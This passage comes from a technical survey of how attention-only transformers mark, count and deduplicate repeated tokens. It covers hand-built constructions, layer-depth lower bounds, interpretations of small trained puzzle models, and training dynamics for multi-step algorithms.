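Other representations of the rank give larger leads but need more dimensions or other components. If each rank has its own direction in the residual stream, a query matches its own rank with a score of 1 and all others with 0, but this takes one dimension per rank. Nearly orthogonal directions reduce the number of dimensions to roughly the logarithm of the number of ranks. Layer normalization can instead rescale the pair $(r, 1)$ to a fixed length, which places the ranks on an arc of a circle, so the dot product of two such pairs is highest when the ranks are equal. This works even if only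 $r/i$ and $1/i$ are available, because the rescaling cancels the $i$. The lead of the right rank still shrinks as the ranks grow, and Yang and colleagues warn that considerable error builds up under softmax.

### Replacing an MLP with attention heads

An attention-only model can also imitate the missing MLP. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, proved that one attention head can do the work of one hidden unit. Each position attends only to itself and to a constant "bias token", which resembles BOS. If the hidden unit's input is $x$, the head gives the position itself a score of 0 and the bias token a score of $-x$. The position's weight on itself is then $1/(1+e^{-x})$. Its value is $x$ and the bias token's value is 0, so the head outputs

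$$\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This is the SiLU function, which many MLPs use as their nonlinearity. An input of 2 gives 1.76 and an input of −2 gives −0.24. With suitable scaling, SiLU stays within about 0.02 of GELU, another common choice, and comes as close as desired to ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with 0.

For deduplication with a small alphabet, this takes only a few heads. The cookbook's recipe for a function made of $n$ straight pieces takes $n+1$ hidden units. Three pieces are enough to turn the four possible values of $u$ into $r$ and $r^2$, so four heads could do the recoding. They would need their own layer between counting and retrieval.

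A large language model would need many more extra heads. Huben and Morris calculate that GPT-3, which has 96 heads per layer, would need another 49,152 in each layer to replace its MLPs. The MLPs have only about twice as many parameters as the attention layers, but replacing them would take about 500 times as many heads as the model already has. Each extra head is small, with an internal dimension of 1, but most of the scores it computes are unused.

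They go to waste because each position may use only two of them. The ordinary causal mask allows more, so the construction needs a special one. Huben and Morris show that the QK circuit can imitate one by adding a large number $\Omega$ to the permitted scores. If there are $N$ positions, the other scores lie between $-b$ and $b$, and no weight may be off by more than $\varepsilon$, it is enough that

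$$\Omega > \ln(N/\varepsilon) + 2b$$

The residual stream also needs an extra dimension for every position. In an example based on GPT-2, they calculate $\Omega$ to be about 1.6 billion. They seem to have entered 8 for a quantity they had just bounded at 64, and using 64 gives about 13 billion. Either way, they expect numbers this large to interfere with standard training methods such as dropout and weight penalties. The theorem therefore shows that suitable weights exist but gives little reason to expect training to find them.

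### Writing the earliest unused letter

The next-letter rule avoids the middle-rank problem because the model always has to select the earliest unused position. That position is an extreme, and a linear score can always pick out an extreme.

Take the setting of the RASP version, with the input at positions 1 to 6 and a marker at position 7. In layer 1, a head at the last position attends equally to the marker and to the $m$ letters written so far. The marker contributes nothing to the average, so the head stores a mixture in which each written letter has a share of $1/(m+1)$. In layer 2, the query carries this mixture and each key carries a letter and its position. The score for input position $j$ is

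$$s_j = -10\,j - 400 \times (\text{share of letter } j \text{ in the mixture})$$

BOS gets a fixed score of −75, and attending to it makes the model write "end". The position embeddings give the marker and the answer scores too low to matter. The model then works through the example as follows, with scores rounded to whole numbers:

| Written so far | 1: b | 2: a | 3: b | 4: c | 5: a | 6: d | BOS | Next |
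|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −10 | −20 | −30 | −40 | −50 | −60 | −75 | b |
| b | −210 | −20 | −230 | −40 | −50 | −60 | −75 | a |
| b a | −143 | −153 | −163 | −40 | −183 | −60 | −75 | c |
| b a c | −110 | −120 | −130 | −140 | −150 | −60 | −75 | d |
| b a c d | −90 | −100 | −110 | −120 | −130 | −140 | −75 | end |

The highest score in every row is at least 10 above the next, so its position gets more than 99.99% of the attention. One head in each of the two layers is enough, without an MLP or a second representation of the rank.

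*Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) examines a task close to the first half of this rule. One-layer attention-only models read a list without repeats and must give equal probability to every token not in it. A single head could do this by averaging the tokens in the list and lowering their logits. The order of the list doesn't matter, so the model doesn't need to retrieve anything.

The penalty for a written letter shrinks as the answer grows, from 200 to 80 in the table, because each letter has a smaller share of the mixture. It must still outweigh the whole range of position scores. If the model always writes the letter with the highest logit, a slope of 10 per position is larger than necessary, because any slope above $\ln 2$, about 0.69, gives the earliest unused letter more weight than all later positions together. Even with a slope close to $\ln 2$, an input of 1,000 positions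 with 26 different letters would need a factor of nearly 19,000 instead of 400.

### Finite scores and long inputs

All these constructions fail once the input is long enough. In the marking head, the weight on BOS at a first occurrence falls as more letters come before it. It reaches 1/3, the value for the second b in "b b", when the number of other letters equals $e^{\beta}$. This is about 148 letters for $\beta = 5$ and about 22,000 for $\beta = 10$, so the score only has to grow with the logarithm of the length.

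The counting head has two further problems. With a score of −10, each repeat still counts as 1/22,000 of a letter, so 11,000 repeats would put the count off by half a letter. The weights for neighbouring ranks also get closer together as rank increases. The difference is 0.05 between ranks 3 and 4, but less than 0.0001 between ranks 100 and 101.

Rounding makes any head that spreads its attention fail on long enough inputs. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) cites an observation by Merrill and Sabharwal that if a transformer rounds every number to a fixed precision, all the attention weights round to zero beyond some input length. To avoid this, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang leave the sums inside attention unrounded, while some constructions in the cookbook put the square or cube of the position into the position embedding, so that scores grow with the length of the input.

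### Relation-based and inventory-based counting

Behrens and colleagues distinguish two ways to count how often a letter occurs. In relation-based counting, attention compares the current letter with all the others, as the marking head does. The count then lies along a single direction, so one hidden unit can extract it. In inventory-based counting, attention only mixes the letters together, and an MLP with a hidden unit for every letter makes the comparison.

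Their relation-based construction with softmax is the marking head with $\beta = 1$. In a sequence of length $L$, a letter that occurs $k$ times gives BOS a weight of $e/\big((k+1)e + L - k\big)$. For $L = 10$ and counts of 1, 2 and 3, this is 0.188, 0.168 and 0.152. Such a low score works because the length is fixed and every position attends to the whole sequence. It would fail under a causal mask, because a first occurrence at position 6 would give BOS a weight of 0.26, while the second letter of "b b" would give it 1/3.

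Without BOS, the weights on the letters sum to 1, so any direction that all letters share has the same strength in the output however often the current letter occurs. A model without BOS must therefore either drop the softmax or keep an inventory to recover the count. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) finds a similar contrast on a task that calls for a response only at a trigger token. At the other positions, softmax attention went to BOS, while attention with ReLU in place of softmax put almost no weight on BOS.

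For an alphabet of $T$ letters, Behrens and colleagues prove that the following sizes are enough for perfect counting:

| Model | Method | Embedding dimensions | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| With BOS, with or without softmax | Relation-based | $T$ | 1 |
| No BOS, no softmax | Relation-based | $T$ | 1 |
| No BOS, softmax | Inventory-based | $T$ | $T$ |

With $T$ dimensions, every letter can have a direction at right angles to the rest. A model can use fewer because counts are whole numbers, so small errors don't change the answer. A sharp softmax also suppresses the partial matches between letters whose directions overlap. With softmax, $\lceil\log_2(T+1)\rceil + 2$ dimensions are enough for either method. A model with BOS can work with four, but this requires such extreme precision that Behrens and colleagues had to set the weights by hand. None of their trained models learned such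 a solution.

An attention-only model can still keep an inventory if it has another layer. A later head can attend from a position to itself, with the current letter in the query and the mixture in the key. Their product is the letter's share of the mixture, which the MLP would otherwise have to extract. Marking repeats doesn't require this extra layer, since the relation-based head with BOS can do it in one.

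### What a single layer cannot do

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs can implement an induction head. A single layer can do the same task only if it is very large. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) shows that if the layer has $h$ heads, $m$ dimensions and $p$ bits of precision, $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to the input length $n$. With two layers, the number of heads and dimensions can stay constant and the precision need only grow with $\log n$.

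Their proof turns the transformer into a message between two people. Alice holds a string of bits, Bob holds the number of one bit, and Bob must find out what that bit is. If only Alice may send a message, it must be as long as her string, since she doesn't know which bit Bob wants. Now suppose that her bits are 1 0 1 and Bob wants the second. They jointly write the sequence

```
0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?
```

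Alice's bits are at positions 2, 4 and 6. Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants and zeros in the other odd positions up to 5. At the final question mark, the induction task is to output whatever followed the previous question mark, which is the bit Bob wants, here 0. An attention head computes a weighted average, so Alice can summarize her positions with one average vector and one total weight per head. Bob combines these with his own positions and reads off the answer. If a small layer could solve the task, Alice's message would be shorter than her string, which is impossible. Adding an MLP after the attention layer doesn't help, because Bob can already apply any function to the result.

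The same argument shows why one layer can mark repeats but has trouble counting distinct letters. Suppose Alice writes any selection of letters from an alphabet of $T$, and Bob adds one letter followed by a marker. If the model counts the distinct letters at the marker and Alice also sends her own count, Bob can compare the two to learn whether his letter was among hers. Her message must therefore contain about $T$ bits, so the size of the layer has to grow with the alphabet. One head per letter is a solution of that size. When the model marks repeats, it gives the answer at Bob's letter. The head's query then depends on a letter Alice doesn't know, so she can't prepare a short summary, and the argument no longer applies.

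Chen and Zou (2024), in *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?*, prove a related limit for attention-only models that must recognize patterns of repetition. The model reads three letters and reports at a final token whether they follow the pattern AAB or ABB. One layer fails, however many heads it has, but two layers with one head each succeed. With ReLU attention, which their main proofs use, a single layer's output at the final token is a sum of separate contributions from each letter at each position. AAB and BBA together contain an A and a B in every position, and so do ABB and BAA. The model's scores for the first pattern must therefore add up to the same total for both pairs, but a correct model would need a positive total for one pair and a negative total for the other. Softmax divides the contributions by a total that differs between inputs, so this argument doesn't directly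 apply to it. Chen and Zou extend a companion result, about looking up answers in a context, to softmax, but only for a single head.

This is consistent with the one-layer marking head, which puts its mark at the repeated letter. Another layer has to move the mark to the end of the sequence.

### How many layers do dependent steps need?

C-RASP is a variant of RASP whose programs count the positions so far at which some condition holds, and compare such counts. A program's depth is the number of counts nested inside one another. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang prove that programs of depth $k$ recognize exactly the same languages as $k$-layer transformers that have a causal mask, have no position embeddings, and round all numbers outside the attention sums to fixed precision. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) gives an upper bound on width of twice the number of variables in the program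 plus a constant, and notes that nearly orthogonal directions might lower it.

Each additional layer makes new tasks possible. Let $L_k$ be the set of strings with exactly $k$ alternating blocks of a's and b's, so that "aabbba" is in $L_3$. A transformer with $k+1$ layers can recognize $L_{k+1}$, but no transformer with $k$ layers can. The proof removes one level of counting at a time, fixing more of the string's beginning and end at each step, until a program of depth 1 remains. Such a program can't detect the order of the symbols in the part that isn't fixed, but the number of blocks depends on that order.

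Trained models came close to this limit. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang used a prediction version of the task, which in theory requires two fewer layers than there are blocks. On $L_5$, three-layer models reached 100% accuracy, while two-layer models reached 51%. On $L_7$, five-layer models reached 100% and four-layer models reached 49%. However, ten-layer models reached only 62% on $L_{12}$, although ten layers are enough in theory.

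For deduplication over a fixed alphabet, the theory implies that two layers are necessary and sufficient to output, for example, the third distinct letter at a marker after the input. One layer isn't enough, because "b a c d" and "b c a d" contain the same letters but have different third letters. With two layers, a program can check for each letter whether there is a position where that letter first occurs and exactly three different letters have appeared so far. Both conditions depend only on counts of single letters, which are available in layer 1. This is the shortcut with one head per letter, and it relies on MLPs to combine the conditions.

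A chain of dependent steps doesn't always need one layer per step. In the $k$-hop task of *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), the model applies induction repeatedly. For "baebcabebdea", one hop from the final a leads to b, the letter after the previous a. A second hop starts at that b and leads to c, the letter after the previous b. Transformers can do $k$ hops with a number of layers proportional to $\log k$, because a layer can join two chains of hops into one twice as long. They can't do better if a widely believed conjecture about parallel computing holds. Composing a series of different functions takes more layers. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang describe a result by Chen, Peng and Wu that $k$ layers need an impractically large width to compose $k+1$ functions, while adding one more layer reduces the width to a modest size.

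MLPs and layer normalization can also substitute for depth. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov data*, compare architectures on $k$-gram prediction, where the model finds earlier places at which the last $k$ symbols occurred and predicts from what followed them. An attention-only transformer can do this with two layers if the first has $k$ heads, each looking back a different number of positions. With one head per layer it needs roughly $\log_2 k$ layers, each of which doubles the stretch of text that a position holds. (The exact figure in the paper, $\lceil\log_2(k+1)\rceil$, appears to leave out the final matching layer. For $k=1$ it gives one layer, where the paper's own separate proof uses two.)

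Three layers with one head each are enough for a standard transformer, whatever the value of $k$. It packs the last $k$ symbols into one vector by giving each symbol twice the weight of the one before. Comparing these vectors has the same problem as retrieving a middle rank, since a longer vector can have a higher dot product than an equal one. Layer normalization removes the difference in length, so equal histories get the highest score. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) later reduced the number of layers to two.

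Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that, for $k \geq 3$, attention-only models with one head per layer need at least $1+\log_2(k-2)$ layers to match $k$ symbols in this way. The proof assumes that every layer except the last attends by position alone. They saw this attention pattern in a trained two-layer model, but a model that removes duplicates by marking them can't use it, because its first layer has to search for equal letters.

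## What do models trained on tasks about repeated tokens actually learn?

Hand-built constructions show that attention heads can mark first occurrences and count them, but trained models may learn a different solution. Researchers have analysed three small attention-only models trained on tasks about repeated tokens. One counts distinct letters, one finds the earliest letter that has occurred only once, and one picks whichever of two names is not repeated. None of them writes out a deduplicated list or follows the plan of marking, ranking and retrieving.

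### Eight heads that count ten letters

Bau Lab's two-layer puzzle model reads a BOS token, ten letters from a to j, and an answer marker, where it predicts the number of distinct letters. It predicts every count from 1 to 10 correctly in a held-out test set. The model has no positional embeddings, so it gets information about order only from the causal mask. This matters little because the number of distinct letters doesn't depend on their order.

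According to Eric Enouen's analysis, *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, the model splits the alphabet into four groups, and each head in layer 2 counts one of them:

| Letters | What happens in layer 1 | What the head in layer 2 does |
|---|---|---|
| b | b stays separate from the other letters | Attends to b if present, otherwise to BOS |
| f | f stays mostly separate | Attends to f if present, otherwise to g, d or h |
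| a, d, g, h | Each letter leaves a record at later positions | Reads the records from a late position |
| c, e, i, j | Each letter leaves a record at the answer marker | Attends less to BOS for each letter present |

To test this split, Enouen replaced the output of one layer-2 head at a time with its average. Accuracy fell to 0% on inputs that contained the head's letters and stayed at 100% on inputs that didn't. The predicted count dropped by about the number of distinct letters in the input that belonged to that head. This selective effect would be hard to explain if the model counted first-occurrence marks, because all letters would then depend on the same heads. The result depends on the average used. About 65% of random ten-letter sequences contain b, so an average over such sequences would keep much of b's contribution. The size of the drop suggests that the averages were close to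 what each head outputs when its letters are missing.

The mechanism for b is the simplest. In layer 1, no other letter attends to b, and b attends only to itself or BOS. Enouen attributes this to b's strongly negative key scores. These explain why other letters don't attend to b, but b's attention to itself must also depend on its query. Because b doesn't attend to other letters, its vector picks up nothing from them and remains easy to recognize. The b head in layer 2 can then detect b directly from the answer marker. This head averages nearly identical vectors, so three copies of b have about the same effect as one, as counting distinct letters requires.

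The mechanism for f is less tidy. In layer 1, f gives 62% of its attention to itself and also picks up some information about a, d, g and h. This doesn't affect their count, because the head that counts them never attends to f. The f head attends to f if present, and otherwise to g, d or h. The difference between these two cases is again one. Enouen does not explain where the head attends when f, g, d and h are all missing, as in a sequence of ten a's.

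The other eight letters share the four heads of layer 1. Each head searches for one letter when the query comes from another letter, and for a different one when the query comes from the answer marker:

| Head in layer 1 | Query from a letter other than b or f | Query from the answer marker |
|---|---|---|
| First | a | i |
| Second | h | j |
| Third | d | c |
| Fourth | g | e |

A head can do both jobs because its QK circuit scores pairs of tokens, and the marker has a different query from the letters.

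In the first head, every letter after an a, except b and f, attends only to the a, so its position receives a record of a. The other heads do the same for h, d and g. A position near the end can therefore hold up to four records, and the third head in layer 2 converts their number into a higher count. This head must read from a position late enough to have all the records. It can't select a late position directly, but each extra record raises a position's key score, so late positions tend to get the most attention. When Enouen forced the head to attend to the last letter other than b or f, accuracy was 100%. That position always has all the records, since none of the four letters can first appear after it. Forcing the head to attend to the first position instead gave an accuracy of 0.2%.

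The records for c, e, i and j go into the vector at the answer marker, which provides the queries for layer 2. If none of these letters is present, the query of the fourth layer-2 head matches the key of BOS, and attending to BOS pushes the prediction towards a low count. Each of the four letters that is present adds a vector pointing almost exactly opposite to this query (its cosine similarity with the reversed query is about 0.98). This shrinks the query, so the head attends less to BOS and the predicted count rises by about one. Enouen also forced each layer-1 head to attend to its assigned letter at the marker, and the model still answered every test correctly.

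The scores that Enouen reports for BOS fall unevenly:

| Letters from c, e, i, j present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for BOS | 19.2 | 11.6 | 8.9 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| Attention on BOS, rough estimate | 99% | 85% | 68% | 46% | 25% |

The first letter lowers the BOS score by 7.6 and each further letter by only about 2.7, although each has to add one to the count. The softmax probably evens this out. BOS starts so far ahead that its score must drop a long way before much attention moves elsewhere, and after that smaller drops are enough. The estimates in the last row assume that the model divides its scores by $\sqrt 8$, as is usual for heads with eight dimensions, and that the other eleven positions score 0. On these assumptions, attention to BOS falls by 14 to 22 percentage points per letter, which is much more even than the drops in score.

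### How the contributions add up

For the input "b a b c a d d a b c", the b head contributes one, the head for a, d, g and h contributes two, the head for c, e, i and j contributes one, and the f head contributes nothing. Since the model has no MLPs or layer normalization, these contributions add up in the logits, and the answer is 4.

A sum can select the number 4 even though each letter only pushes towards higher counts, as the curved score that can retrieve a middle rank illustrates. Suppose the logit for the answer $n$ starts at $-n^2$ and each distinct letter adds $2n$. With $k$ distinct letters, the logit is $2kn - n^2$, which is highest at $n = k$. For $k = 4$, the answers 1 to 5 have logits 7, 12, 15, 16 and 15. Each distinct letter adds the same amounts to the logits and moves the peak up by one, which matches Enouen's description of each contribution as a shift to the right along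 the count logits.

Without MLPs, this is easier than retrieval because $n$ is one of ten fixed answers, not a rank the model has just computed. Training can therefore store the curve in the unembedding matrix, and the heads only need to supply a total that grows in equal steps.

### Why detecting every letter is cheap here

A mark-and-count program would need only one head in each layer, for any alphabet. The trained model uses all eight of its heads and has no general mark for first occurrences. It treats the number of distinct letters as a sum of ten yes-or-no answers:

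$$\text{count} = [\text{a present}] + [\text{b present}] + \dots + [\text{j present}]$$

This resembles what Behrens and colleagues call inventory-based counting, which also handles each letter of the alphabet separately. With ten letters, this takes little capacity. The residual stream has 32 dimensions, enough to give each of the 22 tokens its own direction. The four heads in layer 1 cover two letters each, and two heads in layer 2 detect the remaining two letters directly. Enouen describes the solution as having no redundancy.

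Separate detectors also need less precision. In the attention-only version of mark-and-count, the weight on BOS would differ by only 0.009 between 9 letters and 10, and the output would have to distinguish the two cases from that difference. With separate detectors, every letter counts about equally. This may have made the detectors easier to learn, but showing that would take training experiments.

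Enouen's write-up appears to be the only public one on this puzzle, so there is no other account to compare it with. Bau Lab closed submissions on May 31, 2026, and its puzzle page gives no official solution. The forced-attention tests give good reason to trust the main outline of Enouen's account, but they can't show whether the four groups are typical or an accident of one training run. The puzzle's series, Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, provides training scripts as well as weights, so others could train new copies of the model and check whether the same four groups appear.

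### Finding the first unrepeated letter

The series is modeled on monthly challenges from 2023. For the August challenge, McDougall (2023), in *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp*, trained a model to report, after each letter, the earliest letter that has appeared exactly once so far. The model has two layers with three attention heads each, a causal mask and layer normalization, but no MLPs. Each sequence starts with a question mark, where the correct answer is also a question mark. McDougall trained the model on all positions at once and kept the version with the highest accuracy over 50 epochs, about 99%.

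The published solution follows paths from a letter, through a head in layer 1 and a head in layer 2, to the logits. Negative paths lower the logits of repeated letters, and positive paths raise the logits of letters likely to be the answer.

The negative paths start with duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated letter back to an earlier copy of it. In "b a b c a d", position 3 attends to the b at position 1, and position 5 attends to the a at position 2. Because of the causal mask, the signal that a letter is repeated ends up on the later copy. In layer 2, this signal changes the keys through K-composition, so heads attend more to repeated letters. Through V-composition, it also becomes part of the values those heads read, which helps lower the repeated letter's logit. In McDougall's example, a layer-1 head attends from the second and third a to the first, and a layer-2 head attends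 to the repeated a's and suppresses a as an answer.

The positive paths rely on weaker evidence. Heads in layer 1 attend to early letters that differ from the current one, since such letters are more likely to be the answer. At the second letter this evidence is conclusive, because the first letter is the right answer exactly when the second one differs from it. At later positions, an early letter that differs from the current one may still have a copy between them. Heads in layer 2 collect this evidence from many positions, each with a small attention weight, so the positive paths are hard to see in attention maps and become clear only from each path's effect on the logits.

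At position 6 of the example, a and b have both occurred twice, so the negative paths lower their logits. This leaves c and d, which have each occurred once. Positions 5 and 6 both hold letters other than c and can attend to it, but no position follows d yet. The positive paths should therefore favour c, the right answer.

As in the counting model, the heads in layer 2 divide up the alphabet. One handles *a* and *c*, another handles *d*, *e*, *f* and *j*, and the third handles *b*, *g*, *h* and *i*. Even a single path can treat letters differently. For example, the pair of heads that suppresses a repeated *a* also raises the logit of *c* when *c* appears early. McDougall suggests that a more even split of the letters might work better, and says the model could have implemented a better algorithm in many ways.

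As an illustration, one such algorithm needs three heads. A head in layer 1 marks repeats. In layer 2, one head attends to the marked positions and strongly lowers the logits of the letters there, while another attends more to earlier positions than to later ones and raises the logits of their letters. With large enough weights, the earliest unrepeated letter always has the highest logit on inputs up to a fixed length. The trained model also suppresses repeated letters and favors earlier ones, but it spreads these two functions over all six heads and mixes them letter by letter.

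McDougall left the model's remaining weaknesses in and warned that they might make it vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Judging from the mechanism, the model could wrongly choose a repeated letter if many positions attended to its early copy and the negative paths were too weak to cancel their support. It could also rank two nearby unrepeated letters in the wrong order, because the evidence for the earlier one would be only slightly stronger. Several people sent in good solutions to this puzzle, unlike the counting puzzle, and McDougall rated those by Andy Arditi and Connor Kissane joint best.

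This task is closer to full deduplication than counting is. A model could follow the next-letter rule by raising the logits of early letters and lowering those of letters it has already written, which would require only a small change to the negative paths.

### Picking the unrepeated name

Adhikari's symbolic version of indirect object identification, the task of picking the name that has appeared only once, removes everything but the names. Each sequence consists of a BOS token, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a middle marker, where the model must predict the other name. The correct answer is B for "A B A" and A for "A B B". With six names there are $6 \times 5 \times 2 = 60$ possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them. A model with perfect accuracy therefore solves the complete task, but there are no unseen inputs to test whether it has learned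 a general rule.

A one-layer model with a single head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. The head attended about equally to both names, and each name mainly raised its own logit. Adhikari concludes that one head can't both detect the right name and copy it.

In a one-layer model, a head that only copies names can get at most one of the inputs "A B A" and "A B B" right. For "A B A", it must attend more to B than to both A's together, and for "A B B", it must attend more to A than to both B's together. But the scores of the first two names don't depend on the third. If the head attends more to B than to the first A in "A B A", it also attends more to B than to A in "A B B", where the second B adds to the total attention on B.

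With two heads, the one-layer model solved all 60 sequences. It had no more parameters than the one-head model, because each head used only four of the eight dimensions. The first head is additive. It attends to the first two names about equally, regardless of which one is repeated later, and raises the logits of both. The second head is contrastive. On average it puts half its attention on the third name and about a quarter on each of the first two, and its output points mostly in the direction of the correct name minus the incorrect one.

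A simplified version shows why the sum works. Suppose the first head adds 1 to the logit of each of the first two names, and the second head lowers the logit of every name by the share of attention it receives. For "A B A" this gives:

| | A | B | Any other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive head | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Contrastive head | −3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Total | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |

B wins. The additive head keeps the four absent names from winning, and the contrastive head separates the two that remain.

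The weights of the trained heads partly match this division of labour. Adhikari examined the eigenvalues of each OV circuit, which show whether the head returns a direction with the same sign (copying) or the opposite sign (suppression). The additive head's eigenvalues were all positive. Half of the contrastive head's eigenvalues were positive, and the other half were complex with negative real parts. The contrastive head therefore copies in some directions and suppresses in others, whereas the one in the simplified version only suppresses.

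In Adhikari's explanation, the contrastive head attends to the returning name and to whichever of the first two names does not return. A one-layer model can't switch its attention this way for any particular pair of names, because each of the first two names gets the same score in "A B A" as in "A B B", so the ratio of their attention weights is also the same. The switch can appear only in an average over many pairs, and only if the scores differ from name to name. The trained head thus seems to rely partly on particular names as well as on a general rule.

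The model also uses position. When Adhikari gave all names the same average embedding, the additive head still attended to the first two names, and the contrastive head attended mainly to the third. A model trained without positional embeddings reached only about 70% accuracy. Positions let the model add the first two names and subtract the third. A one-layer model that lacks them can use only how often each name occurs (0, 1 or 2 times). It must choose the name that occurs once, but a logit that rises or falls steadily with the count can't be highest at the middle value.

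Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, which performed about as well. Its first head attends from the middle marker to the first two names, like the additive head. At the third name, the same head attends differently depending on which name is repeated, which it can do because the query there comes from the repeated name itself. The third name's position can therefore store which name matched, and the second layer attends mainly to that position.

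To find out how the second layer uses the first, Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from the input to the queries, values or keys of the second:

| First layer's output removed from | Drop in accuracy | Sequences out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | about 100% | 60 |
| Values | about 93.33% | 56 |
| Keys | about 26.67% | 16 |

Queries and values matter most. But according to the abstract of the version published in July 2026, the model composes information "primarily through query-key interactions", which doesn't fit Adhikari's own measurements. Intervening on the queries reduced accuracy to zero, which is worse than random guessing, so the intervention must have pushed the model towards wrong answers as well as removing useful information.

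That version of the paper also suggests, based on this result, that an optimizer finds composition across layers more easily than two separate heads in one layer. The evidence is weak because both models learned the task, and the two-layer model also has larger heads and more parameters.

GPT-2 small solves the English version with a longer chain of heads. Adhikari suggests that such circuits may be more complicated than the task requires because large models train on many tasks at once. But the symbolic task is also easier because each name has a fixed position, unlike in English sentences.

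### Larger alphabets and longer inputs

All three models make much of the final choice in the logits. The heads raise the logits of some answers and lower those of others, and the model picks the answer with the highest total. A hand-written program would more often compute a mark or a rank first and then use attention to fetch a single item. Adding up evidence works well when there are only six or ten possible answers, each with its own logit. It also needs one fewer dependent step, because no attention head has to select the answer.

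The counting model would have the most trouble with a larger alphabet. An eleventh letter would need its own route to the output, but the existing routes are all in use. A model of the same size trained on 100 letters would have to make each head detect many letters at once, or learn to compare letters with each other as the mark-and-count program does. A single head can in theory find a matching token whatever the vocabulary or input length, so detecting any one letter is not the difficulty, but counting is strictly harder (*When Can Transformers Count to n?*, 2024).

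Longer inputs should affect the counting model's four groups differently. The b head would hardly change, because extra letters draw little attention from b or BOS. The head for c, e, i and j is more fragile because it depends on how much attention BOS keeps, and every additional position reduces that amount. Under the assumptions behind the earlier estimates, one of these letters in a ten-letter input leaves BOS with 85% of the attention. In a twenty-letter input it would leave 74%, which is closer to the 68% that corresponds to two letters, so the model would tend to count too high. This would be easy to check, since a model without positional embeddings can run on twenty letters unchanged.

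For the model that finds the first unrepeated letter, it is hard to test the effect of length separately from alphabet size. After 40 random letters from an alphabet of ten, fewer than one letter on average has occurred exactly once, so a useful test on long inputs also needs a larger alphabet. On such inputs, the model's positive paths would probably fail before its negative ones. The right answer may first appear far into a long sequence, so an early position is no longer good evidence, and the small attention weights would have to spread over more positions. The negative paths match a letter with an earlier copy, which is the same operation at any length, as long as the attention scores are high enough.

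The additive and contrastive heads could in principle handle many more names, since adding two names and subtracting a third doesn't depend on how many others exist. The trained heads would be harder to extend. Each has four dimensions for six names, so the names already overlap, and any scores tied to particular names would have to change as the list grew. Longer input is a more serious obstacle because the additive head finds its names by position. If two extra tokens came before the names, it would add the wrong tokens. Adhikari notes that the study did not explore varying sequence lengths.

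## When does training find a step-by-step algorithm?

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss at that moment, where the loss measures how far the predictions are from the correct answers. This can make a multi-step algorithm hard to find even when suitable weights exist. In the rank program for deduplication, a head that marks first occurrences doesn't improve the predictions until another head counts the marks and a third uses the counts to retrieve letters. Those two heads have no useful input until the marks exist.

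### Why the first step gets so little reward

A small calculation illustrates how fast the problem grows. Suppose each step has a strength that starts at 0.01, and the product of the strengths has to reach 1. For three steps, the loss is $(1-abc)^2$. Its gradient with respect to $a$ is $-2bc(1-abc)$, which starts at only about −0.0002 because $b$ and $c$ are tiny. If time is the number of updates multiplied by a small learning rate, training takes this long:

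| Dependent steps | Time until every strength reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 49 |

Adding $(1-a)^2$ and $(1-ab)^2$ to the loss rewards the intermediate results. All three strengths then reach 0.5 after about 1 unit of time instead of 49, with $a$ first, $b$ second and $c$ last.

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which an attention-only transformer must follow one item through a series of reorderings of $N$ items. The input lists $k$ of these reorderings. They alternate with $k$ others that stay fixed, which the model has to learn from the data. The paper proves that about $\log_2 k$ layers are enough to perform the task. But it also proves that if every training example has the full length $k$, a broad class of learning methods used as a stand-in for gradient descent needs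 a number of examples or a running time that grows exponentially with $k$.

Including shorter chains removes the exponential growth, whether they come before the long ones or are mixed in with them. In the mixed case, the layers still learn in order. While a layer attends evenly to everything, its output carries no information about the item, so the gradient for the layers after it is zero. The proof relies on a simplified training procedure with some weights fixed in advance, but Wang and colleagues saw the same contrast in a standard transformer with MLPs. It learned chains of length 4 from 100,000 examples of lengths 1, 2 and 4, but not from examples of length 4 alone.

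Even in a single head, the attention weights and the output layer depend on each other. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) studies a one-head model that must report whether a string contains a particular letter. The model has to infer which letter from the training examples. If all letters have the same effect on the output, moving attention from one to another changes nothing, so the attention weights get no useful gradient. The output layer can learn first, because even evenly spread attention gives it some information about which letters are present.

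With an alphabet of 50 letters, ordinary training followed this order. The output weights separated first, and the attention weights started to move noticeably only around step 31. Han and Ghoshdastidar also trained the two parts separately:

| What they trained | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 50% |
| Output only | 86% |
| One attention step, then output | 76% |
| One output step, then one attention step | 100% |
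| Both together | 100% |

The order mattered less when the string had to contain two particular letters. The model for that task had four heads and reached 94% with only its attention trained. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that with several heads, a random output layer may already favour one of the right letters.

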